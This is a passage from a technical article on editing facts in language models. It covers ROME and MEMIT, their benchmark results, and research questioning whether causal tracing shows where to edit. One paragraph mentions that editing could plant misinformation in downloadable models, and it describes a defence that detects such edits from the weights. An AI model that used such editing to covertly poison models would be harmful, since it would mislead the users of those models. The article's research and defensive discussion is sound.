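The first factor is the same for every x, so keys that overlap with the edited one pick up part of the new fact. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the landmarks most at risk of moving with it are those with similar keys. Meng and colleagues designed CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts with this in mind, choosing subjects they expected to lie close to the edited one inside the model.

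In a real model, the matrix that ROME adds can stand out clearly. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, split edited matrices into rank-one components ordered by size. On GPT-2 XL, the largest component was almost parallel to ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 (1 is a perfect match). Deleting it restored the model's original answer for 87% of edits. The update stood out less in newer models. On Llama-3-8B, the similarity was 0.20 and deleting the largest component reversed only 5% of edits, although deleting the top 15 reversed 80%.

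On GPT-2 XL, ROME writes a fact more strongly than anything else in the matrix it edits. Training is very unlikely to have stored each of thousands of facts that strongly. A successful edit shows that the layer can hold a fact in this form, but it is weaker evidence that the layer held the original fact that way.

### Results on CounterFact and zsRE

On CounterFact, ROME was the only method tested that did well on efficacy, generalization and specificity together. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made to a fresh copy of the model:

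| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| KnowledgeEditor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
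| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of 1/efficacy, 1/generalization and 1/specificity. The group chose it because one very low score lowers it much more than it lowers an ordinary average. For example, the version of MEND that they trained on CounterFact also gave the new object to almost every neighbouring subject. Its harmonic mean is 14.9, while its ordinary average would be 67.5.

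Among ROME's rivals, plain fine-tuning fell short on specificity and constrained fine-tuning on generalization, as they had on GPT-J. KnowledgeEditor and MEND fell short on both. Knowledge Neurons, the method of Dai and colleagues that adjusts a handful of neurons, rarely changed the answer, which is what one would expect if facts are spread over many neurons.

Across 2,000 edits on GPT-J, ROME scored 91.5, compared with 68.7 for constrained fine-tuning and 63.2 for MEND. MEND's efficacy was 97.4%, but its generalization was only 53.6% and its specificity 53.9%. On the smaller GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large, ROME scored 87.4 and 88.2, so its score rose slightly with model size across this range.

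CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the original one, which is a loose criterion. ROME met it by a wide margin on GPT-2 XL, where the new object was more probable by 97.9 percentage points on the edit prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases. MEND's margin was 70.9 points on the edit prompt but only 12.2 on paraphrases.

The specificity score deserves more suspicion because CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts don't mention the edited subject, so they can detect only leakage through similar keys. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a harder version, CounterFact+, which puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. For example, a statement that the Space Needle is in Paris might come before a question about where Pike Place Market is. The edited key is then active earlier in the text,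 and attention can carry the new value to a question about a different subject.

ROME's developers also designed CounterFact and ran the rival methods themselves. To help the rivals, they searched for the best layer to fine-tune and retrained MEND and KnowledgeEditor on the new dataset. Outside researchers have since repeated the ROME part of the comparison. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) used the released code to make 5,000 separate edits each to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and obtained overall scores of 89.35 and 89.32 respectively.

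They also found that the code doesn't follow the paper's formula. It uses the averaged key in some places and the key from the plain prompt, without a random passage in front, in others. Correcting this left the GPT-2 XL score almost unchanged at 89.18 and raised the GPT-J score to 92.22, so the published results don't depend on the mistake. For a few subjects, however, the two keys differ so much that the denominator is close to zero and a single edit ruins the model. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured an average denominator of 0.04 in such cases on GPT-2 XL, compared with 9.60 normally.

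On zsRE, ROME performed about as well as its rivals. Across 10,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, the edited model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edit questions and 88.1% of the rephrasings. A MEND editor trained on zsRE scored 99.4% and 99.3%, and KnowledgeEditor, also trained on zsRE, scored 90.0% on rephrasings. Without that training, MEND scored 75.9% and 65.3%. ROME's advantage on this test was that it needed no training set of edits. Its large lead on CounterFact came from leaving facts about neighbouring subjects unchanged, which zsRE hardly measures.

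### What the edited models wrote

To test whether an edited model knew a fact or merely repeated a sentence, Meng and colleagues also had the edited models write freely. One edit changed the field of Pierre Curie, a physicist, to medicine. After the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL described Curie as working with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. It still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. MEND and KnowledgeEditor both moved Millikan into medicine, and KnowledgeEditor's text broke down into repeating the word "medicine".

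Models edited with ROME did not always write consistent text. After an edit making the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt, GPT-J wrote that his parents came from Frankfurt but that he was born and raised in Hanover. The group counted this among the edits that worked well.

Fifteen unpaid volunteers then compared texts about 50 inserted facts. For each fact, they ranked passages from the unedited GPT-2 XL, a copy edited by constrained fine-tuning and a copy edited by ROME, without knowing which was which. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text, rather than the fine-tuned model's, as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The automatic fluency measure, which detects repeated words, had shown practically no difference between the methods (621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning), so it misses a kind of damage that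 readers notice. The comparison is limited because it had only 150 judgements on each question and constrained fine-tuning was already known to generalize poorly.

### The limits of the method

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its developers offered it more as a tool for understanding how models store knowledge than as a product. They tested only simple associations, not logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They also warned that an edited model makes up plausible details about the new fact. For example, an edited GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie invented the first vaccine, which was false and not part of the edit.

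They also worried that someone could use the same procedure to plant misinformation in a model that people then download. Youssef and colleagues found a partial defence. They trained GPT-2 XL on 600 edited matrices to name the object each edit had inserted, using the weights alone. It then named the right object for 99% of new edits. With Qwen2.5-7B, their method reached 91%.

An edit also works in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" doesn't change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so altering both takes two edits. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) tested edited facts in reverse and found that most existing editing methods did badly.

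*The Reversal Curse* (2023), which showed that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", cites the fact that ROME's edits work in only one direction as circumstantial evidence that models store each direction of a fact separately. That inference is shaky because ROME writes a value under the subject's key and nothing under the object's, so its edits would tend to work one way regardless of how the model stored the original fact.

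More recent evidence suggests that the trouble with reversed facts lies partly in retrieval, since models can recognize reversed facts that they often fail to produce. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. When models could pick the answer from a list, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested.

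An edit fitted to one key may have no effect when the question comes from the other side of the statement, even in a diffusion model, which reads in both directions and can fill in a blank anywhere in a sentence. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) addresses this by writing the fact under two keys, one computed from each side of the statement.

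## Whether a fact's location tells one where to edit

ROME's choice of layer rests on the assumption that a fact is best changed where the model retrieves it. Meng and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 XL by editing at every combination of layer and token. On average, edits worked best at the last token of the subject, where generalization and specificity both peaked in the middle layers. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalized poorly, disturbed other facts, or both. Generalization was highest at the 18th layer, inside the region that tracing had identified. The researchers concluded that they accurately understood both where and how the model stores facts.

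Layer numbers can differ by one between papers, because some researchers count from 0 and others from 1. The 18th layer of GPT-2 XL, for example, is layer 17 in EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods.

The sweep is good evidence that the last subject token is the right token to edit. It is weaker evidence about which layer to edit, because it compares average tracing effects with average edit scores. Suppose six of ten facts trace to layer 6 and four to layer 18, but editing layer 6 works for all ten. Both averages would peak at layer 6 and appear to confirm each other, even though tracing identified the wrong layer to edit for four facts. Detecting this requires comparing the tracing and editing results for each fact.

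### Comparing trace and edit for each fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues at Google Research and the University of North Carolina made that comparison in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). Their main model was GPT-J, on which Meng and colleagues had also demonstrated the tracing pattern and ROME's edits, so a difference in model size can't explain why the two groups disagree.

From about a tenth of CounterFact, they kept the 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and recorded the largest effect at any token as the tracing effect for the middle layer of the five. They then used ROME to insert CounterFact's false answer at nine different layers in turn: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, counting from 1. Layer 6 is ROME's usual choice for GPT-J. They expressed the tracing effect as a share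 of the probability that the noise had destroyed, and the success of an edit as a share of the largest possible gain:

rewrite score = (P(new answer, after edit) − P(new answer, before)) / (1 − P(new answer, before))

A rewrite score of 1 means that the edit made the new answer certain.

Facts with a strong trace at layer 6 were no easier to change there than other facts, although they should have been if the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it. The correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts had their strongest traces at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet ROME's average rewrite score at layer 6 was 99%.

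Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor could predict:

| Information used to predict the rewrite score | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Choice of layer and tracing effect | 94.8% |

Once they knew which layer ROME had edited, knowing the fact's trace as well added 0.1 percentage points.

Most of the variance behind the 94.7% probably comes from the contrast between layer 28, the last one tested, and the rest, since ROME averaged above 96% at every other tested layer. With so many scores near the ceiling, tracing had little variation left to predict. Scores on paraphrased prompts are a fairer test because they varied more within each layer. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in those scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. Tracing therefore helps slightly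 to predict how well an edit generalizes, but far too little to be useful for choosing a layer.

The result held on zsRE, on GPT-2 XL, with ten-layer tracing windows and with the tracing effect taken only at the last subject token. It also held when the group located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of adding noise and restoring them. The group then repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, in case most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them. Tracing still added only 0.2 points to the variance explained.

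### Four variants of the editing task

Tracing recovers a true answer from a damaged prompt, whereas an ordinary edit makes the model give a false answer to an intact one. Hase and colleagues designed four variants of editing that are closer to tracing, to see whether the link would reappear. They tried each with ROME, with MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers) and with constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. The table uses their example prompt, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and gives the largest gain in variance explained from tracing across the four methods.

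| Task | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the usual task) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when noise hides the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Make it answer "Spain" even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

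The Fact Erasure result is perhaps the most surprising, since knowing where a model stores a fact should help most for removing it. Matching the number of edited layers to the number of restored layers made no difference either.

Fact Forcing is the closest match to tracing because it uses the same noisy input and the same target. It has little practical use, but it was the only task where tracing made a clear contribution, and only with fine-tuning; the gain with ROME was 0.3 points. Hase and colleagues attributed this link to the noisy input, because changing the target answer, or switching between raising and lowering its probability, had not produced a comparable one. That fits the earlier worry that a trace partly measures how a model behaves on corrupted text. Even in Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

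### Why layer 6 works anyway

Every layer adds to the hidden state, so Hase and colleagues suggested that an edit in one layer can override what five or ten other layers contribute, whether they come before or after it. They summarized this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP layer could hold any fact equally well. If they are right, a trace shouldn't predict which of the middle layers is best to edit. The near-zero correlations are then compatible with the conjecture, and are evidence against using traces to choose among those layers. However, ROME also had high rewrite scores at layers 1 and 25 of 28, which are outside the middle.

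Hase and colleagues pointed out a difficulty with their explanation. Each layer depends on receiving the right input from the layers before it, so it should matter where a fact enters the sum. They cite a 2021 paper by Zhao and colleagues on swapping layers. Meng and colleagues had used the same paper to support their conjecture, but Hase and colleagues take it to show that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

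Benz and colleagues examined a case that may show what overriding looks like. They used a ROME edit at layer 17, counting from 0, to change Elon Musk's birthplace in GPT-2 XL from South Africa to Germany. They then converted the hidden state after each layer into word probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. Before the edit, "South" became the most probable word at about layer 42. After it, "Germany" was the most probable by layer 24. This earlier appearance suggests that the edit did not simply replace the object of the old fact. An edit at layer 7, where the trace had located the fact, gave similar results. The case covers only one fact, but it agrees with the larger experiment.

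The choice of layer still affected the results in Hase and colleagues' tests. Edits to early and middle layers generally gave better rewrite and paraphrase scores, but edits to later layers did less damage to the model's general knowledge of the subject. They measured this damage by how much an edit lowered the probability the model assigned to descriptions of the subject that it had written before the edit. Adding this measure to the overall score reduced the differences between layers and moved the best region slightly towards the middle of the network.

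### What a successful edit proves

The original argument for ROME ran together three claims:

- causal tracing finds where information about a fact passes through the model;
- an edit at the traced place changes the fact;
- the success of that edit proves that the model stored the fact there.

Hase and colleagues credit tracing with revealing the role of the MLP layers at the last subject token, and their data do not contradict the claim about information flow. Edits succeeded at the traced place, as they did almost everywhere. But if edits work equally well at layers with strong and weak traces, success at a layer doesn't show that the fact is stored there. The data also refute the assumption linking these claims, that a stronger trace at a layer makes for a better edit there.

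In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) challenged the inference that a successful edit shows where information is stored. They studied truthfulness instead of single facts, using Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's Llama that follows instructions. Earlier researchers had chosen 16 of the 1,024 attention heads (the separate units that make up attention layers) in a similar model because a simple classifier could best tell true answers from false ones using those heads' outputs. Adding a fixed vector to these outputs made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this and found that the same treatment often had no noticeable effect when applied to 16 random heads, which seems to confirm that the chosen heads are special.

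Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed vector with the best edit they could train for each set of heads. The chosen heads now did about as well as training the attention outputs of the whole model, but the random heads often did too. The first comparison had shown only that the fixed vector suited the chosen heads. When they limited the edit to one head, 5 of 24 random heads still matched training the whole model, and none of the five had stood out in the classifier test. If editing works equally well in several unrelated places, success in one of them doesn't show that truthfulness is located there.

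The experiment doesn't carry over directly to ROME. It concerns attention heads and a general trait, and its edits were learned from thousands of training pairs, while each ROME edit uses a single statement. But ROME also finds its value vector by optimization, so a search at many other layers might find a vector that works as well.

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a reason to expect that ROME-style edits can work in a layer whether or not it recalls the fact. They showed that a rank-one edit is approximately equivalent to changing an MLP layer's activity along a single direction. For some facts, they found a direction where such a change made the model strongly favour a false answer, although replacing the layer's entire activity did not. If the layer supplied the fact, replacing all of its activity should have worked at least as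 well. The change along one direction apparently affected the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in every MLP layer that lies between two components exchanging the relevant information, so ROME-style edits should be possible in all of those layers.

This is hard to settle because nobody knows the true location of a fact in an ordinary model. Comparing localization methods shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that remove knowledge from models, fixes which weights will hold certain knowledge before the model sees the data, so researchers can check whether a method finds those weights. However, knowledge planted in chosen weights may not be arranged like knowledge from normal training.

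### Editing the lookup mechanism itself

One reply to Hase and colleagues is that causal tracing identifies the wrong parts of the model to edit. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argued that methods which measure effects on the final answer tend to select the parts that turn a retrieved fact into output. Editing those parts can change one form of the answer but leave the fact available to other questions. The researchers proposed editing the MLP layers that look up the fact instead.

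They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using CounterFact and a set of 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. For the athletes, they trained simple classifiers to read the correct sport from the hidden states after each layer, and treated the layers where accuracy rose sharply as the lookup layers. CounterFact has too many different answers for that method, so there they identified the components that write the answer into the output, then looked for the MLP layers with the largest effect through those components. They fine-tuned only the selected parts on 16 or 64 false facts at a time, and kept the number of trainable weights the same for the lookup layers and the parts chosen by tracing.

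When Guo and colleagues changed the sports of individual athletes, only edits to the lookup layers carried over substantially to multiple-choice questions, beating the alternatives by more than 40 points. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly overwritten facts after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

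The classifier results suggest the reason is that edits guided by tracing left the old fact in the model and blocked or outweighed it in later layers. After these edits, the classifiers could still recover the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly. An ordinary rewrite score can't detect this because it measures only the final answer.

The advantage was smaller on other tasks. For changing every player of one sport to golf, most choices of components worked about equally well. Editing the lookup layers also gave the most robust edits on CounterFact, but the retraining test was uninformative there because hardly any overwritten facts came back under any method.

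Guo and colleagues called the relation between localization and editing "more nuanced" than Hase and colleagues had claimed, but the two sets of results are compatible. Guo and colleagues also found that edits guided by causal tracing were often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. They showed that knowing the mechanism can make edits harder to undo or evade, which is a more demanding goal than a high rewrite score. But they chose one set of lookup layers for a whole group of facts, so they didn't show that knowing where an individual fact sits helps to edit it.

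### Choosing one layer for every fact

Tracing is still a common way to choose layers. Kwon and colleagues, for instance, edited the block of neighbouring layers with the largest total tracing effect in each of their six models. Some later results support the practice. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about speech, the layers and word positions with higher average tracing effects also gave better edits. That comparison covers only a handful of configurations and uses averages, so it has the same weakness as ROME's original sweep.

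Even on average, tracing results don't always match edit success across layers. Park and Jo ranked the layers of two diffusion models by tracing effect and by edit success. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked far beyond the layers at which the tracing effect had faded. Two other ways of locating the facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so a faulty trace is unlikely to explain the low correlation in Dream. More probably, Dream's facts can be changed over a much wider range of layers than it mainly uses to recall them.

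Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, asked how much one could gain by picking the best layer for each fact. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with the corrected version of ROME, trying every layer on five datasets. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that did best across the whole dataset, which they called a golden layer. These are the rewrite accuracies on the familiar CounterFact and on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts that proved harder:

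| Model | CounterFact, best layer per fact | CounterFact, one layer | WikiBio, best layer per fact | WikiBio, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 100.00% | 98.71% | 88.97% | 82.56% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 100.00% | 99.95% | 100.00% | 99.12% |
| Gemma3-12B | 100.00% | 100.00% | 92.96% | 85.38% |

Choosing a separate layer for each fact could gain almost nothing on CounterFact. The possible gains on WikiBio are larger, but they overstate what a real method could achieve, because the researchers picked each fact's best layer after seeing the results. All the scores are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers fed the model the correct earlier words of each answer (teacher forcing) instead of letting it write the answer itself.

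The best layers to edit depended more on the model than on the dataset. For GPT-2 XL, they fell between layers 12 and 19, counting from 0, a range that includes the layer ROME had used. Testing every layer on about a tenth of a dataset was usually enough to find one that did nearly as well as the best layer on the rest of the dataset.

To avoid that search, Datta and colleagues proposed Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA), which scores each layer without making any edits:

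score(L) = sum over sample facts of gₗ · g′ₗ

Here gₗ is the gradient of the model's error on the old answer with respect to the weights of layer L, and g′ₗ is the same gradient for the new answer. The dot product is large when the layer's weights strongly affect both answers and similar weight changes would favour both. LGA discards layers with extreme scores, then selects the layer with the highest remaining score. It ran roughly 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer.

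On GPT-2 XL, LGA gave an overall editing score that was on average 1.94% higher than with causal tracing. The largest gains came on Gemma3-12B, where LGA raised rewrite accuracy on WikiBio from 68.2% to 81.2%. On zsRE, it raised that model's accuracy on rephrased questions from 70.4% to 88.0%, but specificity fell from 94.2% to 77.4%. An older gradient method did slightly better than LGA in a few settings. Layers chosen by causal tracing beat randomly chosen ones on zsRE in all three models, so tracing is a usable guide to a good region even though it reveals little about individual facts.

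The mathematical case for LGA is weaker than its results. To a first approximation, the smallest weight change that lowers the error on the new answer by δ has size δ/‖g′ₗ‖. A high LGA score guarantees that ‖g′ₗ‖ is not too small, so the edit need not be large. But choosing the layer with the largest ‖g′ₗ‖ would be a more direct way to keep edits small. Datta and colleagues tried this on WikiBio. It matched LGA on LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, but on GPT-2 XL its overall score was 0.49, compared with 0.73 for LGA. The old answer's gradient evidently contributes something useful in that model, but the derivation doesn't explain what.

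## MEMIT: writing thousands of facts at once

ROME's formula writes one fact at a time, and when it is run repeatedly on the same model, the edits soon damage one another. Each update forces the layer to return exactly the new value and protects other keys only through the covariance C, which Meng and colleagues estimated on the unedited model. C doesn't include facts inserted by earlier edits, so each new edit also shifts the layer's output for earlier subjects with overlapping keys, and these shifts accumulate in the same matrix. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that ROME worked well for up to 10 edits and deteriorated from 32.

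Unlike ROME, MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) solves for all the new facts together and spreads the change over several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J).

### Solving for many facts together

Let the columns of K₀ be ordinary keys and the columns of M₀ their values. Let K and V hold the keys and values of the new facts in the same way. MEMIT looks for the matrix W′ that minimizes

‖W′K₀ − M₀‖² + ‖W′K − V‖²

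The first term is the error on the old pairs and the second is the error on the new ones. ROME requires the error on its new pair to be zero, whereas MEMIT only counts it against the total. Setting the derivative to zero gives the normal equations:

W′(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + VKᵀ

If the old matrix W was already the best fit to the old pairs, then WK₀K₀ᵀ = M₀K₀ᵀ. Writing W′ as W + D and subtracting this leaves

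D(K₀K₀ᵀ + KKᵀ) = (V − WK)Kᵀ

With C₀ for K₀K₀ᵀ and R for V − WK, the update is

D = RKᵀ(C₀ + KKᵀ)⁻¹

The residual R has one column per fact, giving the difference between the value needed for that fact and the layer's current output. The inverse downweights directions that are common among the old keys, as in ROME, and directions that many of the new keys share.

As with ROME, the group estimated the average covariance of the old keys from Wikipedia text, but they now multiplied it by a weight:

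C₀ = λ × average of kkᵀ

Since K₀K₀ᵀ is a sum over keys, λ amounts to the number of ordinary keys the update has to protect. The group set λ to 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for GPT-NeoX.

The example from the ROME section shows what the softer constraint does. W is the identity matrix, the five ordinary keys give C₀ the diagonal entries 4 and 1, and the key (1, 1) should return (1, 3).

- The residual is R = (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2).
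- C₀ + kkᵀ has the rows (5, 1) and (1, 2).
- kᵀ(C₀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹ is (1/9, 4/9).
- So D has the rows (0, 0) and (2/9, 8/9).

The edited matrix returns (1, 2.11) for the key (1, 1), a little over half of the way from the old value to the new one. For a single fact, MEMIT's matrix is always ROME's matrix multiplied by a fraction, and the fraction approaches 1 as λ shrinks:

| Update | Edited key (1, 1) | Common key (1, 0) | Rare key (0, 1) |
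|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, λ = 50 | (1, 1.22) | (1, 0.04) | (0, 1.18) |
| MEMIT, λ = 5 | (1, 2.11) | (1, 0.22) | (0, 1.89) |
| MEMIT, λ = 0.5 | (1, 2.85) | (1, 0.37) | (0, 2.48) |
| ROME | (1, 3) | (1, 0.40) | (0, 2.60) |

A smaller λ writes the fact more fully and disturbs the other keys more. Real models show the same trade-off. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues found that raising λ steadily improved specificity and fluency while lowering efficacy and generalization, with the best overall score near 10,000. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, varied it on Llama-3-8B, editing a single layer with batches of 1,024 facts:

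| λ | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.5% | 89.0% | 53.0% |
| 50,000 | 97.7% | 92.7% | 73.2% |
| 100,000 | 88.0% | 81.7% | 80.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 33.2% | 31.2% | 87.6% |

Efficacy was lower at 10,000 than at 50,000, which would not be expected from the small example. Presumably the layer was by then damaged enough to make some of the new answers wrong as well.

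The choice between a hard and a soft constraint matters little. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* introduces EMMET, a batch version of ROME that keeps the exact constraint, and reports nearly the same results as MEMIT for up to 10,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-2-7B. The two methods also did similar harm to Llama-2-7B's performance on general language tasks. The paper suggests that matching each key exactly gains little because the key is an average over several contexts and only approximates the real one. A simpler reason is that EMMET adds a small constant to the diagonal of a matrix before inverting it, to keep the calculation numerically stable. With that constant, EMMET's formula is algebraically the same as MEMIT's with a different weight on the old keys, so the results should agree.

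### Spreading the change over several layers

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the range of layers that MEMIT edits. They traced 501 facts in GPT-J and repeated the severing test, and found that freezing the MLP outputs made a large difference up to about layer 8. They had used this kind of evidence to pick one layer for ROME, but for MEMIT they edited the whole range. Every layer adds its output to the same hidden state, so six layers can each supply part of a change.

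The procedure has two stages. For each fact, the first stage uses gradient descent to search for a target hidden state z that makes the model give the new answer. This search takes place at the subject's last token in the last layer of the range, which is layer 8 in GPT-J. The six layers must together produce the difference between z and the current hidden state h.

The second stage edits the layers in ascending order. Layer l receives this share of the gap:

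share for layer l = (z − h) / (8 − l + 1)

MEMIT therefore assigns a sixth of the gap to layer 3, a fifth of what remains to layer 4, and so on until layer 8 gets all that is left. After each update, it runs the model again to recompute the keys and h, because changing one layer alters the input to all the later ones. Later layers thus make up part of any shortfall in earlier ones. If the gap is 6 units and layer 3 delivers its full unit, layer 4's share is a fifth of 5, or 1. If the soft constraint limits layer 3 to half a unit, layer 4's share is a fifth of 5.5, or 1.1.

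In the group's own comparison on GPT-J, editing more layers improved efficacy, generalization and specificity. Editing late MLP layers, or attention instead of MLP layers, worked considerably worse. But the benefit of editing more layers depends on the number of facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* reports that one layer was enough for batches of up to 1,024 facts in GPT-2 XL and 4,096 in GPT-J, and that several layers did better on larger batches. In Llama-2-7B, one layer was enough for only 256 facts, and using more layers did not help with larger batches.

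Dividing the gap evenly is also a crude rule. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, tested each layer's share alone on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama-3-8B by adding it to that layer's output without changing any weights. The last layer's share raised the probability of the new answer by nearly 1, while the first layer's raised it by less than 0.1. The test is not quite fair, because MEMIT isn't designed for an early share to work alone. But when the researchers searched for a separate target at each layer, every layer could produce the new answer by itself. The early shares pointed in noticeably different directions from those targets, so an early layer seems to need a different change, not just a smaller one.

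Li and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the error in the weights, and this bound grows with batch size and distance from the last layer. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the error itself grows. Their remedy computes separate targets for the first and last layers of the range and doesn't edit the layers in between. With 2,000 CounterFact facts, written in successive batches of 100, it raised MEMIT's efficacy on Llama-3-8B from 65.7% to 99.6%.

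### Ten thousand edits

Meng and colleagues compared four editors by writing 10,000 facts into GPT-J. They ran ROME once per fact on the same model, and gave the other methods all the facts together. On zsRE, MEMIT was far ahead:

| GPT-J, 10,000 zsRE facts | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| MEND | 19.4% | 18.6% | 22.4% |
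| ROME | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% |

After 10,000 edits with ROME, GPT-J answered almost none of the unrelated questions correctly. Plain fine-tuning of one layer, with a penalty on large weights, performed better than both ROME and MEND. The group thought this was probably because fine-tuning applies its objective only once.

CounterFact's false facts gave a similar ranking:

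| 10,000 CounterFact facts | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 293.9 | 67.6 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 618.4 | 23.1 |
| ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 | 50.3 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 | 85.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, no edit | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 620.4 | 23.7 |
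| MEMIT on GPT-NeoX | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 606.4 | 82.0 |

Several of these figures are misleading when read alone. MEND has the best specificity of the four editors, at 83.0, but its edits had almost no effect on GPT-J. The unedited model scores 83.5 on specificity, and its efficacy is within a point of MEND's. MEND adds up the gradients of all 10,000 edits and passes them through its editor network together.

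ROME's three scores of about 50 are no better than chance, since each one records which of two objects the model assigns a higher probability. The ROME-edited model's text also no longer had much to do with the subject, and a measure of its similarity to reference articles fell from 29.4 to 3.3. The fine-tuned model could no longer write usable text, and its fluency score had more than halved, even though its overall score was 67.6.

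The group also tested the methods at 17 batch sizes between 1 and 10,000 facts. MEND did well with one fact, but was declining rapidly by 6 and had lost all efficacy before 1,000. With only a few facts, ROME generalized somewhat better than MEMIT but had slightly lower specificity. MEMIT did best with large batches, but by 10,000 facts it had lost about ten points of specificity.

On the larger GPT-NeoX, the group ran only MEMIT, editing layers 6 to 10. The overall score was slightly lower than on GPT-J, but one comparison between two models with different settings can't show whether size was the cause.

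Two smaller demonstrations used true facts. After the US elections of November 2022, the group wrote the winners into GPT-J, with 100% efficacy and 94% generalization. They also inserted 289 facts about which constellation a star belongs to, raising the model's accuracy from 53% to 86%.

### Time and limits

Writing 10,000 facts into GPT-J took 7.4 hours with MEMIT, 12.3 hours with ROME, 29 minutes with fine-tuning and 98 seconds with MEND, not counting the time to train MEND's editor network. MEMIT spent about six and a half hours of its time searching for the targets z, one fact after another. Those searches are independent and could run in parallel, but ROME's have to run in sequence because each edit starts from the model the previous edit produced.

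Meng and colleagues tested 27 relations separately, with 300 facts each, and found some harder to edit than others. Every method had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays. For that relation, and for the one linking a product to the company that owns it, MEMIT gained generalization only by losing specificity. Like ROME, MEMIT writes facts in one direction only, and the group again tested only simple associations.

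### How facts in one batch interfere

The MEMIT formula shows how the facts in a batch can get in one another's way. For the key of fact i, the layer's output changes by

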